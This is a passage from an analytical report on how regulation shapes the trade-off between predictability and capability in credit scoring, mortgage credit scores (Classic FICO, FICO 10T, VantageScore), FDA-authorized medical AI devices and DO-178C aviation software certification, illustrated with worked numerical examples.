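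In one early approach, companies built a simpler model to imitate the complex one, then explained the simpler model. Its reasons could differ from the ones that actually decided the application, which Regulation B forbids. The approach failed badly enough that FinRegLab advises lenders not to use it for notices.

According to the 2021 review, even a good tool can give different reasons for the same applicant after the model is retrained on new data or its settings are changed. The reasons also depend on the choice of comparison group, as they did with the scorecard. Lenders can reduce the problem by grouping similar variables, so that six measures of late payment appear as one reason, but FinRegLab cautions that careless grouping can hide what the model is doing.

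Bücker and colleagues conclude from their case study that such tools can make complex credit models about as interpretable as scorecards. That is reasonable for a bank that wants to know which variables matter, but it goes too far for an applicant who wants to check her own score. She could do so with the three-line table but not with a list of Shapley values.

### How much of this demand is required

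Schwartz and colleagues report that logistic regression and similar models still dominate default prediction. They also cite a November 2024 European Banking Authority report in which 54% of European banks used AI for credit scoring or assessing creditworthiness. These findings are compatible because the 54% is a share of banks, not of models or loans. A bank that uses machine learning for one type of credit card counts as a user even if it uses scorecards for all its other loans. A bank could also use AI to choose variables and still rely on logistic regression for the final score.

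The duty to give reasons creates some of the demand for explainability, but it doesn't explain why so many US lenders still use logistic regression. They could also comply by using constrained models or explanation tools.

A comparison between banks and other lenders supports this. Both have to send adverse action notices, but FinRegLab reports that nonbank lenders are more likely to use models with thousands of variables, while banks prefer fewer. The notices alone can't explain this difference. Bank supervision is the most obvious explanation, but banks' older computer systems and different customers may also contribute.

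Banks give several reasons for preferring simple models that don't depend on regulation. The framework, which FinRegLab drew up with a group of banks, mentions the risk that a model with too many variables will fit past loans closely but do worse on new ones. Each variable also needs a reliable supply of data, which costs money to maintain. A bank that limits variables to avoid the first problem is voluntarily choosing predictability, while one that does so to save on data is simply cutting costs.

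Some lenders also use the reasons they have to produce to monitor their models. If the share of refusals attributed to high credit card use suddenly doubles, for example, the lender can infer that its applicants have changed or that the model has started to behave differently. These lenders would probably keep producing reasons even if the law no longer required them.

Banks are also cautious about models that change while in use. FinRegLab reports that banks' credit models stay fixed until developers release an update, and that banks do not widely use continuously learning models or generative AI to decide on loans, because they doubt they can manage the risks. This preference for fixed models is partly voluntary, but the rules probably contribute, because a fixed model gives a bank time to complete its compliance checks before each update.

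The change in US guidance could help separate the two kinds of demand. If supervision was the main reason banks used simple models, large US banks should move to complex ones faster now that supervisors won't criticize them for departing from the guidance. If they keep their scorecards, habit, cost or a real preference for predictability would be better explanations. It is too early to tell, because a bank can take years to replace a credit model and the old guidance ended only in April 2026.

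For now, US law probably requires lenders to give reasons for their decisions, but not to use a scorecard. A large lender can probably meet the legal requirement with a constrained or additive model and lose little accuracy. In the insurer's data, keeping logistic regression accounted for about 10 of the 25 to 30 basis points, and the rest depends on a neural network whose lead is doubtful. XGBoost's lead in FinRegLab's study can't be divided in the same way because the study did not include an additive model. European banks have less choice in the models they use to calculate capital, because supervisors can reject a model for being too complex.

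## Mortgage lending: why an older credit score stayed in use

US mortgage lenders relied on one credit score, Classic FICO, for almost thirty years. FICO, the company behind it, developed newer scores, and so did its competitor VantageScore, which the three big US credit bureaus own. But the companies that buy, insure and invest in mortgages had decades of data on how borrowers with a given Classic FICO score behaved, and no comparable record for the newer scores. Explainability had little to do with why the older score stayed in use.

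Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that dominate this market, buy mortgages from lenders, guarantee them and sell them to investors as securities. They have relied on Classic FICO since the late 1990s, according to *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026), a study FICO commissioned from the actuarial firm Milliman. Classic FICO was the only score they accepted until 2026.

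The two main alternatives are FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both use trended data, which shows how a borrower's balances have changed over time, and count rent payments where records exist. A 2018 law required the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie and Freddie, to set up a process for approving newer scores. Most of the dates below come from FHFA's *Credit Scores*, and the 2028 plan comes from Baynes (2026), *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*.

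| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Fannie and Freddie invite applications from score developers |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 and plans to require both on every loan |
| July 2024 | Fannie and Freddie publish VantageScore 4.0 scores for past loans |
| January 2025 | FHFA postpones the change indefinitely |
| July 8, 2025 | FHFA announces that lenders may choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
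| April 22, 2026 | Fannie and Freddie open VantageScore 4.0 to a limited group of lenders and add both new scores to their rules |
| July 1, 2026 | They publish FICO 10T scores for past loans |
| September 9, 2026 | They open VantageScore 4.0 to all approved lenders |
| September 2028 (target) | They open FICO 10T to all lenders and retire Classic FICO |

The July 2025 announcement had little immediate effect. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said lenders could use VantageScore "effective today". But in November, Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* explained that lenders couldn't submit loans that used the score until Fannie and Freddie had worked out what fees to charge on them.

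### Why a better predictor can fetch a worse price

A credit score is useful to a mortgage investor only if the investor knows how many defaults to expect at each score. Suppose a default costs an investor $60,000, and over many years 1% of borrowers in one band of the old score have defaulted. The investor needs $600 per loan to cover the losses. A new score sorts borrowers better, and its developer expects only 0.9% of borrowers in the same band to default, but the investor thinks the figure could be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.2%. If the investor prices for the worst case, it asks for $720 per loan, which is more than it needed under the old score. If ten years of results then narrow the range to between 0.85% and 0.95%, it asks for $570, which is less than under the old score.

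Those numbers are invented, but many mortgage companies depend on a score in this way. Fannie and Freddie charge upfront fees that vary by score band. Investors use scores to forecast defaults and early repayments, which cut short the interest they expected to earn. If the scoring method changes, they all have to recalibrate their models.

Recalibration is difficult because the gap between two scores varies from borrower to borrower. Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2026) compares FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 on 46 million loans. The average scores were almost identical, at 763 and 765, but only 51.8% of the loans fell in the same fee band under both scores, and about 19% were two or more bands apart. Because the averages already match so closely, shifting one score by a few points wouldn't remove these differences. Classic FICO and VantageScore can also differ widely. In *FHFA sets target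 of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026), an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, describes borrowers with a FICO score of about 642 and a VantageScore of 708.

Letting lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore makes past results less useful for predicting defaults with either score. Suppose two borrowers are equally likely to default. One scores 700 on Classic FICO and 740 on VantageScore, and the other scores the reverse. Their average is 720 on either score. If the lender submits the higher score for each borrower, both are recorded at 740, and the default rate at 740 will be higher than past data on either score would suggest.

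In 2022, FHFA concluded that requiring both scores on every loan would stop lenders from picking the more flattering one, according to documents described in National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*. The 2025 policy dropped that requirement in favor of competition. Milliman calculates that letting lenders choose the score would require higher fees and lead to higher mortgage rates. FICO also opposes lender choice, though it has an obvious commercial reason to.

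### How a new score can acquire a history

A developer can test a new credit score on past loans instead of waiting ten years for a track record. If the credit bureaus have kept old records, the developer can calculate the score each borrower would have had when the loan was made and compare it with how the loan performed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 data of this kind in July 2024, covering tens of millions of loans.

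Lenders had asked for such data for years. When FHFA consulted the industry in 2023, participants repeatedly raised the need for data to analyze the new scores. Before the 2024 release, five trade groups representing banks, mortgage lenders and insurers wrote to FHFA that their members feared the data would be insufficient (Mortgage Bankers Association's *Release of Historical Credit Score Data* (2024)). In late 2025, a spokesman for a group of smaller lenders told Inman that these lenders couldn't use FICO 10T because they had no historical data for it. FICO agreed to release the data that December.

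The order in which the scores reached the market suggests how much this mattered. In their evaluation, Fannie and Freddie recommended approving FICO 10T and rejecting VantageScore 4.0, but FHFA overruled them. VantageScore then had a public history two years before FICO 10T did, and it opened to all lenders two years before FICO 10T is due to open. But politics may also explain the gap. Pulte had criticized FICO's price increases, and a brokers' representative quoted by Baynes said VantageScore's rollout accelerated under his leadership.

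The reconstructed histories also have gaps. They begin in April 2013, the earliest date with reliable trended data from all three bureaus, so they leave out the 2008 financial crisis. They also cover only loans that Fannie and Freddie bought while using Classic FICO, generally with a minimum score of 620. They can't show how people excluded under Classic FICO would have repaid.

Classic FICO was in use during the crisis, but it did not perform well. An opinion article in National Mortgage News supporting VantageScore cites research by Yuliya Demyanyk of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis showing that default rates rose in every FICO band, and by more percentage points among borrowers with higher scores. Even so, investors know how Classic FICO performed in a severe housing crash, while they have to guess how the newer scores would perform in one.

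### How much accuracy the market gave up

Keeping Classic FICO sacrificed capability for predictability only if a better score was available. Most of the evidence on whether one was available comes from companies that sell scores.

Analysts mainly use three measures. Bottom-decile lift is the default rate among the lowest-scoring tenth of borrowers divided by the overall default rate. If that tenth accounts for 32% of all defaults, the lift is 3.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who score below it. If 60% of defaulters and 15% of other borrowers score below a cutoff, the gap there is 45 points. The Gini coefficient is AUC rescaled so that random guessing scores 0, so an AUC of 0.88 becomes a Gini of 0.76.

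Glowacki and Huff's May 2026 study covered nearly 20 million mortgages and found FICO 10T ahead on every measure. Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana (2026) repeated the work on Fannie and Freddie's published data in *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power*. The detailed results in the table come from FICO's account of the first study and from *The GSE Data Is Public*, FICO's account of the second.

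The comparison between VantageScore and Classic FICO is more disputed. VantageScore (2025) reports a clear lead for its score. *'Great Credit Score War' Heats Up* (Sichelman, 2025) reports that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, found that most of this lead disappeared once it corrected two flaws in the method. VantageScore replied that its score was still slightly ahead in AEI's own figures.

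| Comparison | Reported difference | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, May 2026 | FICO 10T's bottom-decile lift 2.7% higher on 2018 loans and 8.1% higher on 2023 loans | Milliman, paid by FICO |
| FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, July 2026 | FICO 10T's K-S about 5% higher without the pandemic years and over 6% higher with them | Milliman, paid by FICO |
| VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO | VantageScore predicts 11.2% more defaults | VantageScore |
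| VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO | Riskiest tenth contains 32.9% of defaults with VantageScore and 32.0% with Classic FICO | AEI, which sells no score |
| FICO 10T and Classic FICO | Up to 5% more approvals at the same risk, or up to 17% fewer delinquencies | FICO |

By AEI's figures, a lender that kept Classic FICO instead of VantageScore would miss nine of every 1,000 defaults in its riskiest tenth of borrowers. That is a very small loss of accuracy in exchange for a long track record. But the opinion article in National Mortgage News lists several studies, including ones by Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, that show a larger advantage for VantageScore.

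The older score probably fell further short of FICO 10T than of VantageScore. If VantageScore finds 329 of 1,000 defaults, a score with 2.7% to 8.1% more lift would find about 338 to 356. VantageScore's *Five Fatal Flaws* objects that the May study used reports from only one bureau, and its *Milliman Misleads* objects that the study left out the pandemic. The July results are harder to dismiss, because Fannie and Freddie's data draw on up to three bureaus and FICO 10T led with or without the pandemic years. Fannie and Freddie, which bear the losses when borrowers default, had also preferred FICO 10T.

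FICO's figures for 10T against Classic FICO are less certain. "Up to" 17% is a best case, and FICO, which sells both scores, needs to give lenders a reason to adopt the new one. Comparisons on Fannie and Freddie's loans may also understate how well Classic FICO works, because the data leave out most of the people it rated as the worst risks.

### What it costs a lender to switch

A modelling study by Deep Future Analytics, which VantageScore has promoted, assumed that switching would cost a small lender $50,000 and a large one up to $1 million. It also assumed prices of $10 for a FICO score and $4.33 for a VantageScore, according to National Mortgage News' *FHFA VantageScore savings sized up, FICO expands in mortgage*.

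At those prices, a lender saves $5.67 per score, or about $17 per applicant if it buys one from each of the three bureaus. A small lender would recover its $50,000 after about 2,900 applicants, and a large one its $1 million after about 59,000. This is a minor obstacle for a busy lender, but a small lender with a few hundred applicants a year could need a decade to recover the money.

FICO objected that the study made false assumptions about prices and left out investors, insurers and rating agencies. The second objection is strong, because those companies rely heavily on a score's track record. A lender also can't complete the switch to a newer score alone. The preparations for FICO 10T include updates to underwriting software, loan delivery systems, pricing and the requirements for mortgage insurers, according to Once.

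### Lenders outside the Fannie and Freddie market

Lenders that keep their loans or sell them elsewhere could adopt a newer score without waiting for Fannie and Freddie. Inman reported in late 2025 that many already used the newer scores for such loans. FICO said that more than 55 lenders, with $557 billion in combined originations, had enrolled in a free program to test FICO 10T alongside Classic FICO. By July 2026, the number had passed 70 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*).

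This is weak evidence that the rule held lenders back. A lender that tests a free score alongside the old one hasn't stopped using the old one. VantageScore says more than 3,700 institutions use its scores, but that figure isn't limited to mortgages. Neither company's figures show what share of mortgages outside the Fannie and Freddie market depended on a newer score. Some of these lenders may also have kept Classic FICO so they could still sell their loans to Fannie and Freddie later.

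The free trials show that cautious buyers want their own record of a new score before they switch. A lender can build that record by running both scores on the same applicants while still using the old one to make decisions.

### Predictability, monopoly and the rule

A lender that sold its loans to Fannie and Freddie had to use Classic FICO, so its purchases don't show whether it preferred a familiar score. FICO's fee rose from about $0.60 in 2018 to $4.95 in 2025, according to an AEI article in National Mortgage News. Because these lenders had no permitted alternative, the fact that they kept buying after an eightfold increase isn't good evidence that they valued the score highly. The requirement gave FICO its monopoly in this market, and the higher prices then became an argument for ending the requirement.

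Predictability better explains why the rule lasted so long after 2022. By then, FHFA had approved two replacements, and Fannie and Freddie wanted one of them. FHFA planned to switch in early 2024, then in late 2025, and then postponed the change indefinitely in response to industry feedback. Some of that feedback was about cost and the number of credit reports lenders must buy, but much of it was about data. The earlier delay is harder to attribute to predictability, since the law, the regulations and the evaluation took more than four years by themselves.

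Lenders quickly began using VantageScore once they had a choice. Its share of newly securitized mortgages rose from 5% in September 2026 to more than 20% in October, according to company figures reported by Rodriguez (2026) in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. Fannie and Freddie had just aligned their fees for the two scores, so a borrower with a higher VantageScore could get a cheaper loan.

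Because of that incentive, the increase is weak evidence that lenders don't value a track record. A lender that sells a loan passes most of the default risk to Fannie or Freddie, so it can choose the score that gets the better price with little concern for how well that score predicts default. A better test would be whether investors pay less for securities backed by VantageScore loans than for similar ones backed by Classic FICO loans, because investors have to forecast how the loans will perform.

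## Medical devices: what approval records show about frozen models

A rule kept an old credit score in use in the mortgage market, and US device rules have a similar effect on medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorize AI products that count as medical devices, and makers generally freeze the model afterwards. The FDA's records are good evidence that frozen models dominate, but much weaker evidence that hospitals want them, because they cover what makers submitted, not what buyers asked for.

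### Review at one point in time

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that later changes its device generally has to file again. For most AI products, that means a new 510(k), an application to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices in the FDA's database, of which 1,553 went through the 510(k) process.

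This approach suits a hip implant, because the one a surgeon fits next year will be the same as the one the FDA assessed. A model that kept learning from patients would soon differ from the version the FDA assessed, and two hospitals that bought the same product could have different models. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after approval, reports that makers generally lock their models. For one class of radiology software, the FDA's definition excludes adaptive algorithms.

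A frozen model's accuracy can still change, because patients, equipment and clinical practice change. Suppose a model finds 90 of every 100 tumours in its first year but only 84 in its fifth, after the hospital has bought new scanners. Each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this kind of gradual decline, because it isn't a reportable event. A hospital that wants predictable performance may therefore be better off with a regularly updated model than with a frozen one.

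### Updating a model within agreed limits

A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, any later change that follows it needs no new application. Congress put this into law in 2022, according to FDA slides. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely impact. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for a model to learn on its own, be put to new uses, or be replaced without restriction.

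IMVARIA's Fibresolve reads chest CT scans and indicates whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung-scarring disease that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 others. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024 along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. The paper lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations.

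The original Fibresolve had to identify more than 30% of patients with IPF and rule it out in more than 80% of the others. Under the plan, any new version had to meet the same two minimums. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure, after allowing for chance.

The update added a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. If those details are missing, the software uses the first version instead, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test. The test ran both versions on the same 300 patients, who came from the study used for the original authorization. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

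| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF correctly identified (of 83) | 34 | 37 |
| Other patients correctly ruled out (of 217) | 188 | 191 |
| Right answers in total (of 300) | 222 | 228 |

The versions disagreed on 10 patients. Since version 2 got six more right overall, it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two new ones. A split at least that uneven would appear by chance about one time in nine, so the improvement may not be real. If it is, a hospital that kept version 1 would give up about two percentage points of accuracy.

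A doctor who had learned where version 1 failed would have little to relearn, unlike the workers in the sorting game whose AI began to fail on different objects. Both versions also had the same main weakness, finding only 11.8% of the IPF cases among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected level. A doctor who knows this can give little weight to a negative result from either version for such a patient.

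The limits in the plan were fairly loose. A new version that found three fewer of the 83 IPF patients than version 1 would probably have passed the comparison between versions, though it might have failed the 30% minimum. Reusing the same patients makes testing quick and cheap, but gives the maker another chance to pass by luck with each update. A hospital that relies on such a plan should ask how much worse an update could be and still qualify.

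### Why so few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, they found 794 devices, of which 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and attribute it to "unidentified barriers".

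Part of the reason must be that the route is new. The FDA authorized the first plan in the third quarter of 2023, more than a year before it finalized its guidance. By Mesko's yearly counts, 460 of the devices from those three years were authorized before 2025. But even if the other 42 of the 43 plans all belonged to devices authorized in 2025, only about one in eight of that year's 335 devices would have had one. Makers probably prepared some of the applications for those devices before the guidance was final, so the share could still rise.

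Cost is another plausible reason. The maker has to prepare a plan before knowing whether it will need the update. If a plan costs $100,000 to prepare and a new 510(k) costs $150,000 (both invented figures), the plan pays off for a single update only if the maker is more than two-thirds sure it will make that update. In the EU, where many updates can require a new assessment, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that paperwork and costs often lead makers to sell static models. This is evidence that makers respond to regulatory costs, but it doesn't show that US plans are too expensive. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience could generally obtain a plan, so inexperience is probably not the main obstacle.

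A plan also covers only changes that the maker can describe in advance. IMVARIA could specify that it would add certain patient details to its model. A maker that expects to rebuild its product around whatever model is best in two years can't describe that change yet, so a plan would be of little use to it.

The remaining explanations are that makers see no demand for updates or that hospitals prefer a product that stays the same. The FDA's records can't confirm or rule out either one. They also don't show that the 751 devices without a plan rarely change, because a maker could release a new version every year by filing a new 510(k) each time.

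Some companies or users evidently find the ordinary process a burden. The FDA recently denied a petition to drop 510(k) review for software that helps detect disease on scans, and reaffirmed change control plans as its preferred way to handle updates, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. But the exemption would also have made it easier to launch new products, so the petition is only weak evidence of demand for updates.

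Researchers could get better evidence by tracing products through successive 510(k) applications and asking manufacturers with change control plans how often they have used them. They could also check whether hospitals promptly install updates they are free to postpone. If hospitals usually postpone updates even when the new version is more accurate, a preference for stability would be a much better explanation for frozen models.

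Hospitals that do accept updates may not notice what has changed. In the study, the makers of only 74% of the 43 devices publicly reported how they would tell users about a change. For 70% of those devices, the maker planned to change the labels or instructions, and for 33%, to put a notice in the software itself. A doctor could easily miss a revised instruction manual and keep trusting the software with patients it now gets wrong. The true figures may be better, since the FDA says its public summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain.

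### Language models and the device list

None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI or a large language model, according to Mesko's September 2026 count. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, also told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized a generative device. The FDA doesn't claim that its list is comprehensive, and in 2025 it was still looking for ways to tag products that contain foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

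The answer also depends on what counts as generative. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) found that more than 100 of 1,016 authorizations used AI to generate data, though none involved a language model. In September 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported that the FDA had cleared software derived from a foundation model. The software detects and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules, which is much easier to test than free text. A maker that restricts what its product does can therefore get some of the benefit of a highly capable model through the existing process.

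Generative products are harder to fit into that process. On August 18, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess them. According to MedTech Dive, the agency's discussion paper acknowledges that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. It suggests assessing such products partly the way doctors are assessed, through exams and supervision. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would weaken the link between authorization and a fixed product.

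The absence of language models from the list is therefore poor evidence that hospitals reject them. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many developers are sticking to uses the FDA doesn't regulate, such as administrative work, until the agency explains what it will require. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Other developers are pressing ahead, and the FDA has given several generative products breakthrough status, which is not an authorization to sell them. One is the software for drafting radiology reports described in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

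### Software that avoids review by showing its reasons

Some software that recommends treatments isn't on the FDA's list because it isn't legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support software if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 listed devices, so most listed devices probably couldn't have qualified, even if a professional could review the basis for their recommendations.

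Suppose two programs recommend drug doses for patients with kidney disease. One shows the patient's test result, the relevant guideline and the calculation used to get the dose. The other, a neural network that uses 500 facts about the patient, is slightly more accurate but shows only the dose. The first program can probably go on sale without FDA review, while the second can't. A developer might choose the first design for that reason alone, even if every hospital would prefer the more accurate program.

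The exemption makes it hard to infer what hospitals want from what they buy. If they mostly use decision support that explains its recommendations, they may value explainability, or the exemption may have given them more such products to choose from. The exemption also depends on whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, not on whether the software would give the same recommendation twice.

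### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A developer can also make a capable system more predictable by limiting what it may do. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes one example. Since October 5, 2026, a pilot approved by Utah has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

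The short list limits the harm from a bad decision even if nobody can predict when the AI will make one. The reviews then show how often it makes one. If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. These figures assume that the physician notices every serious error.

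Patients and clinics give up scope in this arrangement, because the AI can't prescribe a pill or treat a different condition. The arrangement doesn't require a weak model, and a better one would make the physician's work easier. The pilot needed the state's approval, so it is better evidence of what a regulator will accept than of what a clinic would choose. The FDA is trying something similar nationally. Its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data on digital products in use without first getting authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

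### Simulated cases and the capability hospitals lack

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on October 22, that compared Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

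The 47-percentage-point gap doesn't measure how much accuracy a hospital gives up by not using this system, because the journal's cases are much harder than a hospital's usual work. The gap on emergency cases was 33 points, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the system's advantage, but those cases were simulated too. A real patient may forget a symptom or be too ill to answer, and a hospital can ask a specialist about a case that a generalist can't solve.

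The comparison is also between an AI and physicians working without it. To measure how much capability hospitals give up for predictability, researchers would have to compare the system a hospital uses now with the best one it could have bought, with the hospital's own doctors working with each. The FDA hasn't authorized any generative device, so hospitals can't yet buy one for regulated diagnosis and haven't had the option of rejecting one.

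Even for authorized devices, the effect on patients is mostly unknown. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital comparing an old device with a new one on those outcomes would usually have no data for either.

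### What hospitals ask for

Direct evidence on hospitals' purchases is thin. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres do a lot of internal checking of AI tools. She thinks vendors should ensure that their products continue to work well, but in her experience they don't always do so. Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. (The public may disagree, since respondents in the Danish survey cared most about keeping a physician responsible.)

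The groups are asking for reliable performance and for someone else to take the blame when a product fails, not for a frozen model. They also have an obvious interest in moving liability to developers, and lobbying a regulator costs them much less than paying extra for a product with better guarantees.

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) advises hospital leaders to pay closer attention to how makers test their products. It cites a study of 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Freezing a model doesn't help if it was poor to begin with, and the hospital then needs the maker to change it quickly.

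Hospitals that test products themselves have a reason to want fewer updates. If a hospital spends $40,000 checking a model on its own patients, an update every quarter could add $160,000 a year in repeat checks. The hospital might reasonably turn down a small gain in accuracy to avoid that expense. But it might accept the gain if the maker released one well-tested update a year and gave clear notice of what had changed.

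Hospital contracts would be the best place to look for a preference for predictability over capability. A hospital that pays extra for the right to postpone updates, or to keep an old version after a better one comes out, is paying for predictability. One that pays for guaranteed accuracy but lets the maker change the model also wants predictability, though not necessarily a frozen model. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and device firms sent the FDA hundreds of comments on generative devices. Those comments could show what hospitals say they want, but only contracts would show what they are willing to pay for it.

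## Aviation software: what certification rules let buyers choose

Hospitals can choose among hundreds of authorized AI devices, but airlines have much less choice about the software that helps fly their aircraft, because a regulator has to approve it as part of the aircraft. The usual certification standard suits programs that people wrote line by line, and regulators so far accept machine learning only where a failure would do limited harm. An airline that flies without machine learning is therefore mostly following the rules, regardless of what it would prefer.

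The standard is DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards body, wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept compliance with it as evidence that airborne software is fit to fly.

### Five levels of software

DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst harm a failure could cause. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet and how thoroughly the tests have to exercise the code.

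| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover | Lines of code per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | The separate effect of every condition in a decision | 3–12 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision | 8–20 |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code | 15–40 |
| D | Minor | 26 | The main requirements only | 25–64 |
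| E | None | 0 | Nothing | No estimate |

The last column comes from a cost report by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, and reflects industry experience with the previous version of the standard. At those rates, 10,000 lines would take between 156 and 400 working days at level D, and between 833 and 3,333 at level A. These figures are rough, and other cost models in the report gave lower estimates. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, so most of the extra work must come from stricter testing and independent checks.

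At the higher levels, developers must also trace every line of code to a requirement. Suppose the requirement is that the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, may open only if the wheels are carrying weight and the throttle is at idle. An auditor can find the line that implements this rule and the tests that check it. If a line serves no requirement, the developer must remove or justify it.

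The same rule shows why level A needs more tests. At level C, one test with both conditions true may run every statement. Level B adds a test in which the reversers stay closed, for example with both conditions false. But if a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the software would pass both tests and could still open the reversers in flight with the throttle at idle. Level A requires tests that change one condition at a time, which would reveal the mistake. For a decision with ten conditions, this takes at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

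Developers also have to show that the software always finishes in time. If a flight control program must produce a result every 20 milliseconds, a version that always takes 15 is acceptable, but one that usually takes 5 and occasionally takes 25 is not, even though it is much faster on average.

### Why makers switch off parts of a chip

The timing requirement has led aircraft equipment makers to give up computing power for reasons unrelated to AI. Most modern processors have several cores, which run programs at the same time but share memory and the connections to it. A program on one core can therefore slow down a program on another.

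In an invented example, a chip has four cores, and a task takes 10 milliseconds on one core when the others are off. With all four running, it usually takes 12 milliseconds, but it could take 50 if every core needed the memory at once. In 100 milliseconds, the four cores would typically complete about 33 tasks, but the maker can guarantee only eight. With three cores off, it can guarantee ten. If the maker can rely only on guaranteed performance, it is better off using one core, even though that gives up about 70% of the chip's typical output.

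Aviation authorities set out how to deal with this problem in a 2016 position paper, CAST-32A. EASA turned it into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA followed with a matching document in 2024. Both regulators allow multicore chips, but developers have to identify how programs on different cores can delay one another, then limit those delays or show that every program still finishes on time.

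The guidance covers levels A to C and doesn't apply if only one core is active, so a maker can avoid the analysis by disabling the other cores. Some makers may do so because the analysis is expensive, not because the delays are severe. Better methods for rationing access to memory would then let them recover the lost performance on the same chips.

### Why a trained network fits badly

Timing is one of the easier parts of certifying a neural network. A simple network does the same number of multiplications for every input, so it takes about the same time on each run. A frozen network, which stops learning before it goes into an aircraft, can also be deterministic. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the outputs as neither random nor unpredictable, while EUROCAE's page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, describes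 AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The paper's description is more accurate for frozen networks, the kind that regulators are considering.

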